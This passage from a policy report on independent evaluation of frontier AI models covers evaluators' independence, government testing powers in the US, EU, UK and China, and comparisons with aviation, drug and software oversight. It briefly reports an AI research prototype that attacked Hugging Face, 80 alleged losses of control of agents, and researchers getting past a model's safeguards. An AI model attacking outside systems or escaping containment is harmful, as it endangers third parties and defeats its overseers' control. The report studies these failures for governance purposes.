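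The promise would protect only employees. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories want protection for evaluators as well, including from retaliatory lawsuits. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and to set how extensive they must be. Then a developer could not respond to a bad report by ending outside evaluation, though it might still replace the evaluator.

The OpenAI case shows why such protection would be hard to write. People who work with outsiders on safety regularly handle confidential information, so an employer can often find a confidentiality rule that they may have broken. A law that forbade dismissal "for raising safety concerns" would not settle the central dispute, which is why the person was dismissed. Letting an independent body see the employer's evidence in private might work better. The law could apply the same test to evaluators, and require a developer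 that ends an evaluator's access soon after an unwelcome finding to prove that it had another reason. Both rules could still allow employers and developers to act against real leaks.

### Comparing the remedies

The proposed remedies deal with different kinds of dependence.

| Remedy | Selection | Payment | Future access | Other business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | No effect | Removes direct payment | No effect | No effect |
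| Assignment by a third party | Removes the developer's choice | No effect | Helps if the third party also decides on repeat work | No effect |
| Several evaluators at once | Helps if their questions overlap | No effect | Helps if one can report what another leaves out | No effect |
| Disclosure of interests | Readers can allow for it | Readers can allow for it | Readers can allow for it | Readers can allow for it |
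| Fixed terms | No effect | Secures the fee for the term | Secures access for the term | No effect |

Anthropic favours pooled funding in the long run. Until a pool exists, it plans to try different funding arrangements with different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Whether pooling helps depends largely on who controls the pool, since developers who run it jointly may all prefer a lenient evaluator. METR's experience also suggests that pooled funding would not be enough, because METR takes no fees from developers and still worries about its relationships with them.

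Using several evaluators could discourage each from leaving things out, since another might report them. Anthropic expects developers to use more than one at a time, and its agreement with Accenture is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. But this check works only if the evaluators examine some of the same things. OpenAI's four evaluators are mostly answering different questions, so a reader who doubts Apollo's conclusion can't simply compare it with Transluce's. Four evaluators who all hope for a renewal may also be cautious in the same way.

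Disclosure takes little effort, and some evaluators already do it well. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts AI companies' staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff. These facts help readers assess the claims of critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, who questions METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. But readers still can't work out from these facts how much to discount a finding, and disclosure doesn't change the evaluator's incentives.

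A fixed term protects an evaluator only if the developer can't end it early and it lasts beyond the first unfavorable report. Transluce, for instance, will deliver its first findings at OpenAI while hoping for the follow-up intended for early 2027. A two-year term would remove much of that pressure, but an evaluator that stays for many years may grow too friendly with the people it assesses. A guaranteed minimum term and a maximum would deal with both problems, if the developer didn't choose the next evaluator.

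Only a ban on other business would remove that conflict. The Forum's signatories want a ban on significant commercial business, which would probably exclude Accenture. The drawback is that large consulting firms have staff and security systems that a small nonprofit lacks.

### Too few evaluators, and the right to refuse one

Developers can reasonably object to proposals for random assignment because few organisations do this work, and even fewer can judge whether a model is scheming. People with that skill have often worked with the developers' staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that expertise "probably" means that people's careers have crossed. An assigning body that excluded anyone with past ties might be left with people who could not do the job.

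Security is a stronger objection. An embedded evaluator may see unreleased models and the methods used to train them, and attackers have already stolen one of METR's keys. It would be reckless to make a developer give access to an organisation that could not protect what it saw.

The developer could keep a right to refuse an evaluator without regaining the right to choose one. A public body or an independent fund could approve evaluators against a published security standard, then assign one of them. The developer could object, but it would have to show the assigning body a specific weakness or conflict of interest, and the evaluator could respond. If the developer didn't have to give a reason, it could reject three of four qualified evaluators and in effect choose the fourth.

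For specialised work, the list of evaluators may contain only one name. The assigning body then has no real choice, but it can still set the fee, the length of the engagement and the terms for publication, and pay a second team to check what it can. Selection would hardly change, but the evaluator would have much less reason to fear displeasing the developer.

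## What can governments order a developer to do?

Only a public authority could force a developer to accept an evaluator it had not chosen. Most government bodies that test AI models lack this power and, like METR, work with the developer's consent. The European Union has gone furthest in giving officials legal powers over the most capable models. US states mainly require developers to publish safety rules and follow them. The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary promises, although in June 2026 it used export controls to put two models out of use within hours.

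### Institutes that test by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside a government department, not a regulator. No statute gives it the right to see a model or delay a release. It gets access through agreements such as the memorandum of understanding that the British government signed with OpenAI in July 2025, which is voluntary and not legally binding. AISI can tell a developer that a safeguard is weak, and developers have reported fixing safeguards after such warnings, but a developer may still release the model without fixing the safeguard.

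CAISI is in much the same position. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older ones to fit the administration's priorities.

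In that announcement, CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none, and it can test in classified settings. This is better access than most private evaluators get. But CAISI described the changes that follow as "voluntary product improvements". If it found the leaky filter in the earlier example, it could tell the developer, brief other agencies and recommend a rebuild, but it could not make the developer wait for the retest.

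Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* points out that CAISI also lacks permanent legal standing, so a future administration could close it or change its purpose without asking Congress. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent director, receives $10 million a year (about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget) and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP anonymously that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

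Some people think this closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress its findings. Whoever the staff report to, the end of publication seems the more serious loss, because an institute that can't give developers orders has few other ways to put pressure on them.

The centre still writes guidance. In October it helped produce ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They include notifying the government and confirming that agents are contained before letting them resume work. This is sensible advice after the Hugging Face attack, but it is voluntary, so a developer can ignore it.

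### Thirty days of early access

President Trump considered a stronger role for the government in the spring of 2026 and settled on a weaker one. He rejected "overly burdensome regulation" in the opening lines of his 2 June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, those agencies also set the threshold at which a model counts as "covered" and had to design a voluntary framework for developers.

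Under that framework, a developer would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14. The order expressly bars its use to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

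Thirty days is much longer than the four business days SecureBio got with Astra. The period resembles a temporary hold, except that the developer can decline to take part. The order gives the government no power to extend the wait, even if it finds a serious fault on day 25. Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, suggests that participation may still be nearly compulsory in practice, because a developer that refused could expect national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

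The government has kept the framework secret. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the agencies met their August deadline, but the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell what a developer promises when it joins, or what either side expects to happen after a bad result.

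### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government showed that it could stop a model without using any of these procedures. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The government's directive barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

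An outside authority made this decision, whereas OpenAI itself chose to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks government measures, records that the directive took effect on 12 June and was revoked on 30 June.

Anthropic and the government disagree about whether the government had good reason to act. It did so after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, said that the company was complying but that the finding was too narrow to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic later said its own tests showed that weaker models, some of them from other companies, could do everything the report had described. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on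 latest AI models*, a senior official said the cause was the company's reckless response to the problem. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, so the public has little to judge the decision by.

Anthropic then trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. It also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. The government lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them.

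Export controls gave the government more formal authority than any evaluator has had over a US model, and the directive even covered internal deployment. But they are poorly suited to dealing with a dangerous model, because they are meant to keep technology from foreigners and don't help much if the model would be just as dangerous when Americans used it. A company able to verify nationality could have kept serving Americans with the same safeguards. The power also didn't belong to an evaluator. CAISI's parent department issued the order, but another company found the problem, after the US government and UK AISI had both helped test the safeguards before launch.

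Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, told CyberScoop that lifting the controls was good news but criticised the administration's ad hoc policymaking. Anthropic wants a statute that would let the government block unsafe deployments through a transparent process, and says the process in this case was not transparent.

The episode may also have given the government more influence over other developers. About two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A request is harder to refuse when the government has just shut down a competitor's product. But OpenAI may have had its own reasons to start small, so fear of a similar order is only a plausible explanation.

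### The European Union's powers, step by step

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means the models are capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. A model is included by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer has to test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

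The Act gives the Commission a series of powers:

1. *Requests for information.* Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for its technical documents and for anything else it needs to check compliance. It must give the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline.
2. *Evaluation.* Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model itself if the information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do this, and can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code.
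3. *Requested measures.* Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to comply with its duties. If an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, it can also ask for mitigations.
4. *Restriction, withdrawal or recall.* Article 93 also lets the Commission ask the developer to limit the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
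5. *Fines.* Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules, gives misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to carry out a requested measure. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The fines make a "request" under Articles 91 and 93 close to an order. For any company with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, which would be €600 million at a turnover of €20 billion. A likely fine of several hundred million euros would outweigh even the $54 million that a fix and a delayed release cost in the earlier invented example.

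If the Commission's experts find that the filter lets 15% of harmful requests through, the Commission can ask the developer to rebuild it. Before doing so, it may open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer to make the repair. The Commission can then make that offer binding and close the matter. The experts who ran the test only advise and have no power over the model. The Commission decides, so the developer no longer has the final say.

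The process works better for a model that people are already using than for one due for release next week. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and it does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but this is doubtful as a general statement. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold, so officials may well know about the model before its release, but testing it then would probably require the developer's cooperation.

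A recital to the Act creates a related gap by excluding models that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue about whether an AI system that does much of a developer's research is essential to the developer's products. The Commission's authority over models such as the research prototype that attacked Hugging Face is therefore uncertain.

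### When the Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators

The Act itself does not require independent external evaluation. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, contains a commitment to such evaluation. A developer can show that it complies with the Act by signing the Code or in another way. By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had signed. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the commitment, and Meta had refused.

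Signatories promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions.

The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one that has already been through the process or meets the Code's other conditions for a safe reference. The new model can outperform the older one on relevant capability tests by no more than a negligible margin. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no change in its design or safeguards that would raise the risk. This sensibly avoids a full evaluation after every small update. However, the developer makes this judgement first, and might miss a difference that an outsider would have found.

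The second exception applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. With so few evaluators available, a developer could legitimately need this exception, but one that offered poor terms might also get no applicants.

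The Code leaves the decision to release with the developer, which chooses the evaluator and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But the developer must send the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release, and include any reports it has from outside evaluators. If it used no outside evaluators, it must explain why an exception applied. The AI Office will therefore see at least some findings that the developer might have preferred to keep private, and can use its powers under the Act to follow them up.

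The Code also partly addresses the AI Evaluator Forum's concern about retaliation. Signatories promise to give suitable independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against those evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and the disclosure of weaknesses.

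### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission has used the first of its powers, which is to request information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The other set was about safety, and covered security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models. The AI Office headed the documents "Simple request for information". For AI systems that the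 office supervises, a company does not have to answer a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. But for models, Article 91 obliges the developer to supply the information the Commission requests.

When a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier cited the strongest power, saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Commission also has a new panel of 60 independent scientists to support it and a confidential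 tool through which whistleblowers can report breaches.

As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not yet evaluated a model under Article 92, requested a mitigation or fined a developer under these rules. The threat of enforcement may already be changing what developers do, but four months of letters and warnings can't show how the Commission would act if a developer resisted.

### State laws in the United States

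California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its mitigations of them. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though it does not have to involve any. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes a similar approach.

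Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with the auditors themselves. The table describes both as their sponsors drafted them in 2025.

| Measure | Who must be audited | Who chooses the auditor | Who receives the report | What must follow a bad finding | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nobody | The developer, if it wants one | The public gets a summary with each new model | Nothing specific, but the developer must follow its own framework | 1 January 2026 |
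| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | The developer, if it wants one | The public gets a summary with each new model | Nothing specific, but the developer must follow its own framework | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 813 (2025 text) | Developers that volunteer for certification | The developer, from private bodies that the state has approved | The certifying body | The body can withdraw certification, and with it some protection from lawsuits | After enactment |
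| California AB 1405 (2025 text) | Nobody new; it covers audits that other state laws require | The audited company, from auditors enrolled with the state | The audited company | Nothing; the state deals with misconduct by auditors | Enrolment from 1 January 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315 appears to go further by requiring the largest developers to have an independent audit. But if a developer can still hire any qualified auditor it likes, the requirement does little about the problems that arise when developers choose and pay their own auditors.

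SB 53 has more force than the table suggests, because a developer must comply with the framework it publishes. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a framework promised that an outside evaluator would retest a failed safeguard before release, or that development would halt at some threshold, breaking that promise could break the law. But the developer writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A developer that wants to avoid legal risk may also write vaguer promises, with phrases such as "if we deem" and "when available and feasible" that make them hard to break.

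The law also requires large developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office can't use those reports to stop a training run or a release.

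SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of such incidents, if they warn the authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger. Outside evaluators are not employees, so this part of the law probably would not protect them. Nor would it clearly protect an employee who gave the same warning only to an outside safety group. That kind of contact was at issue in OpenAI's dismissals.

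The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have treated an evaluator's warning as evidence that the risk was unreasonable. The amended law dropped the ban on deployment, so a warning matters mainly if the developer's own framework gives it some weight.

SB 813 would make outside audits voluntary but give developers a reason to accept them. Under this approach, which the nonprofit Fathom supported, private bodies would set standards, audit the developers that chose to join and certify those that passed. Certification would help a developer defend itself against later personal injury lawsuits. A developer that ignored a bad finding could lose that benefit, which gives the certifying body some leverage. But the bodies would compete for developers' business,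 and might have an incentive to be lenient, as rating agencies do when bond issuers pay them. Much would depend on how willing the state was to withdraw a lenient body's approval.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 covers more companies than any of the embedded-evaluator agreements. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from a conservative outlet, quotes its main clauses. Each company promises to:

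- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work
- work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same controls
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems

The fourth promise is the most interesting for evaluators because it would give all of them a way to reach the board, which Transluce already has at OpenAI. If a company took the promise seriously, its managers would have a much harder time ignoring an evaluator's finding.

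The Accord is voluntary and imposes no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), so nobody can compel a company to take it seriously. Trump called it "morally binding". It establishes no government-appointed auditor and no common way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so the developer chooses both the auditor and the method. It doesn't mention publication either. A company could hire a friendly firm, give it a narrow question, send a confidential report to the board and reasonably claim to have complied.

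The signatories have since accepted some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said they had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" for a board committee to review compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates will make it easier to notice if a company does nothing. They also leave very little time to choose an auditor carefully, and may favour large firms that can start at once.

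The companies wrote in the Accord that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as a light regulatory approach that moved in the opposite direction from the June order, which had proposed a role for government testers.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A public promise can also acquire legal force if a state argues that a company misled people by making it. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over its development and testing of models, including the Hugging Face attack. The first claim alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety, in violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The second alleges that OpenAI's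 unsafe testing created a public nuisance.

Neither claim depends on a model's release. Quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's choice to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. So a state with no power to approve a model can still challenge how a developer handles it internally, but only after something has gone wrong.

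Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court treated each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a very small sum for OpenAI. The court might instead count violations another way, such as by misleading statement or by user, and reach a far larger sum. An injunction could matter more than the penalties, because a judge could order particular safeguards and punish OpenAI for ignoring them.

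OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major developer has identified. A spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

OpenAI itself reported the 80 incidents to the attorney general's office, and Bonta also cites the company's published research. Using a developer's disclosures against it is fair if they show that it broke the law. But other developers will notice, and their lawyers may advise them to write less down or show outside evaluators less. Compulsory reporting, as under SB 53, reduces this problem because hiding a reportable incident also breaks the law.

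### China's assessments before release

China checks many AI services before the public can use them, which neither the EU nor any US state does. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the system with its provincial offices. In practice registration works like a licence, because a chatbot provider can't lawfully open its service to the general public without it.

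A technical standard from February 2024 describes what the assessment should contain. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. OpenAI and Anthropic publish few pass marks this definite.

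The definite numbers apply mostly to other dangers, though. Many of the 31 risks concern content, such as material that undermines state power or China's "core socialist values", which falls in the first group. Other risks include discrimination, breaches of privacy and the violation of commercial secrets. A model could therefore pass despite being very good at breaking into computer systems, or fail despite being harmless because it discussed politics too freely. The Measures also exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not have covered OpenAI's prototype.

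In China, the developer can assess the model itself or pay a third party to do it. The authorities then review the results and can run their own tests, and the developer needs the state's permission to release the model. METR's agreements, by contrast, have an outsider examine the model but leave the decision to the developer.

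## What happened in other industries where inspectors advise, certify or decide?

Other industries have tried most of these ways of dividing authority, and some have kept records for decades. Five American cases are useful for comparison: accident investigators, a team of software researchers, panels of drug experts, engineers who certify their own employer's aircraft, and bank examiners.

### Accident investigators who can only recommend

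The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent more of them. It can't order anyone to follow its advice, but the law requires the Department of Transportation and its agencies to respond, according to *NTSB Safety Recommendations* by PHMSA, the agency that regulates pipelines and hazardous materials. The department has 90 days to reply in writing and must give reasons if it declines a recommendation. This duty to respond is the third of the six levels of authority set out earlier.

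The NTSB then grades the recipient's response and follows each recommendation until it closes the file, which usually takes several years (NTSB, *Safety Recommendations*). One grade in its *Status Explanation* is for recipients who do more than the board had in mind. The board can also close a file without success, as it did with "unacceptable action" for one of eight important recommendations closed by July 2019 (NTSB 2019).

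From 1967 to the end of 2006, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued more than 12,100 recommendations, and recipients carried out 82% of them, according to AIN's *NTSB* (2007). In the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year*, the figure stays between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. Single-year results would probably vary more, so these look like running totals, in which a bad year would hardly show. Pimentel, a writer for *Flying* magazine, reports a similar figure from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which receives many of the recommendations. The FAA said that about 80% of the time it and the NTSB agree on what to do, though this figure, like the others, is old.

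Recipients are less likely to follow the advice that the NTSB most wants them to follow. A year into its "Most Wanted List" for 2021–2022, the NTSB had closed eight recommendations after recipients completed action on them, and 167 were still open. Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB* reports that 7 of the 19 open aviation recommendations had received an unacceptable response. A low completion rate is expected because the list is made up of unfinished recommendations, but it shows that the 82% includes many easier requests.

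In 2000, the NTSB first asked the FAA to require video recorders in airliner cockpits, so that investigators could see what the pilots had seen and done. Pilots' unions objected that the recordings would invade pilots' privacy. More than 20 years later, the FAA still did not require the recorders. It had to respond each time the NTSB asked, but the NTSB could not overrule a refusal.

A law or contract could easily give AI evaluators a similar right to an answer, but the NTSB's position would be harder to copy. Congress funds the board, no airline chooses it, and it can repeat a recommendation for decades without losing its access to future crash investigations. It also investigates accidents, so nobody can dismiss the danger as hypothetical, whereas AI evaluators often warn about harms that have not happened yet. Many of its recommendations go to a regulator, which can impose the cost on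 every airline at once, while an AI developer that accepts an expensive recommendation may be the only one paying for it.

### Software researchers with a deadline

Google's Project Zero looks for security flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. When it finds one, it sends the vendor a technical description and gives them 90 days to release a fix. If the vendor does so in time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes without waiting for a fix, although it may allow 14 more days when one is nearly ready. If the vendor refuses to fix the flaw, the team publishes the details with its assessment of the refusal.

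Vendors nearly always fix flaws before Project Zero publishes them. Project Zero (2019, updated July 2025) counted 1,927 flaws since it introduced the 14-day extension in February 2015. Vendors fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 within the extension, for a total of 96.9%. The team published the other 60 without a fix. Vendors rarely refuse outright, and declined to fix only 14 (3.7%) of the 376 flaws reported between 2019 and 2021, according to Schoen (2022).

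Project Zero holds Google, its employer, to the same deadline as other companies, and Google does not always meet it. As of 3 November, the 2026 list in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* showed six flaws that had passed their deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's Android software or Pixel phones.

Project Zero's researchers had worked without deadlines for more than a decade, leaving the timing to vendors. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. This suggests that the deadline helps, but the account comes from the team that set the policy, and vendors may have become faster for other reasons. Neowin's *Google Project Zero detected the most vulnerabilities in Microsoft products recently* quotes the team acknowledging that its reports may get unusually quick attention because of the threat to publish. Some vendors have given those reports priority over reports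 without a deadline, so part of the gain may come from handling other researchers' reports more slowly.

Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, argued at a workshop that finding flaws in AI is very similar to finding them in software, according to Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology policy blog. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI security incidents at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed that there were similarities but thought AI flaws were more complex, because they can lie in the model or anywhere in the software around it. She estimated that secure development practices would have prevented about half of the flaws she had seen in AI systems.

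A leaky filter is close to an ordinary software flaw. The developer can reproduce it, and 90 days would be plenty for the four-week repair and retest in the earlier example. A model's tendency to deceive people is much less like a software flaw, because engineers can't find a faulty line of code and replace it. Further training may only make the behaviour harder to detect.

Publishing an unfixed flaw may also do more harm in AI than in other software. Project Zero argues that publishing helps attackers little, because its reports usually cover only one of the steps an attack needs, and the rest take skill and money. But someone with no skill may be able to copy a wording that gets past an AI filter. Evaluators could more safely borrow a practice the team has been testing since July 2025. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it announces that it has done so, naming only the vendor, the product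 and the deadline. An evaluator could do the same for a weakness in a developer's monitoring, and the public would at least know how long the developer was taking.

Project Zero doesn't need a vendor's permission because it can examine software that anybody can obtain. Outsiders can study a released AI model in much the same way, though Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said at the workshop that legal protection for security testing should explicitly cover other AI risks, such as discrimination. For an unreleased model, the evaluator needs the developer's consent, so the contract can include only a publication deadline that the developer accepts.

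### Drug experts who advise a regulator

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug in the United States. Before deciding, it can ask a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence, normally in public, and vote. The FDA does not have to follow the vote.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared 298 advisory committee votes from 2010 to 2021 with what the FDA had done by November 2022. The FDA's action matched the vote in 262 cases, or 88%. The rate was the same for the 207 votes on new drugs, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance. The committees favoured 71% of those drugs, and the FDA eventually approved 78%. If the FDA had ignored the votes and approved the same share at random, it would still have agreed with the committees about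 62% of the time.

The votes against a drug are a better test of the committees' influence. A year after such a vote, the FDA had not approved 58 of the 66 drugs. By November 2022, it had approved 20 of the 60 drugs that committees had not voted on again. The median wait for those 20 was 700 days, compared with 74 for approved drugs that had won the vote. Many companies may have produced better evidence in the meantime, so a late approval doesn't always mean that the FDA overruled its advisers. An earlier study of 2008 to 2015, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), found that when the FDA and its committees disagreed, the FDA was less likely to favor approval. That study followed each case for only a year, which helps explain why its finding differs.

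Daval and colleagues caution that the FDA's agreement with its advisers doesn't prove that they influenced it. The advisers may persuade the FDA, or they may predict what it was already going to do. The FDA might also arrange a committee to get the answer it wants.

The FDA can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. It held 50 committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. The FDA and its advisers had not been agreeing less often before the decline, so there is no clear sign that it was punishing them. The meetings also take a lot of time and money, which may be why it held fewer. In the best-known clash, the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in June 2021 although 10 of the 11 committee members had voted against it. Several members then resigned, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*.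 One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, is a co-author of the study by Daval and colleagues.

AI evaluators usually advise the company that wants to sell the product, whereas the FDA's committees advise a body that can forbid the sale. The FDA also has evidence from clinical trials, for which the company normally sets the measures of success in advance, while nobody has agreed on what evidence would show that an AI model is safe enough. So the 88% figure is no reason to expect AI developers to follow advice as often. The closest equivalent in AI would be experts who advise the EU's AI Office.

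A developer could still ask a panel to vote on whether the evidence supports releasing a particular model with particular safeguards. It could then publish each member's vote and reasons. The executives could ignore the result, but they could not claim afterwards that the advice had been unclear.

### Boeing employees who certified for the government

The FAA certifies that each new aircraft design meets safety rules, but it has never had enough engineers to check everything. US law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer. Some Boeing employees decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design comply, while Boeing continues to pay and manage them. Under the system introduced in 2009, Boeing also selected them. Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff supervised them.

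Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Three inquiries found failures in the way Boeing and the FAA had divided the certification work:

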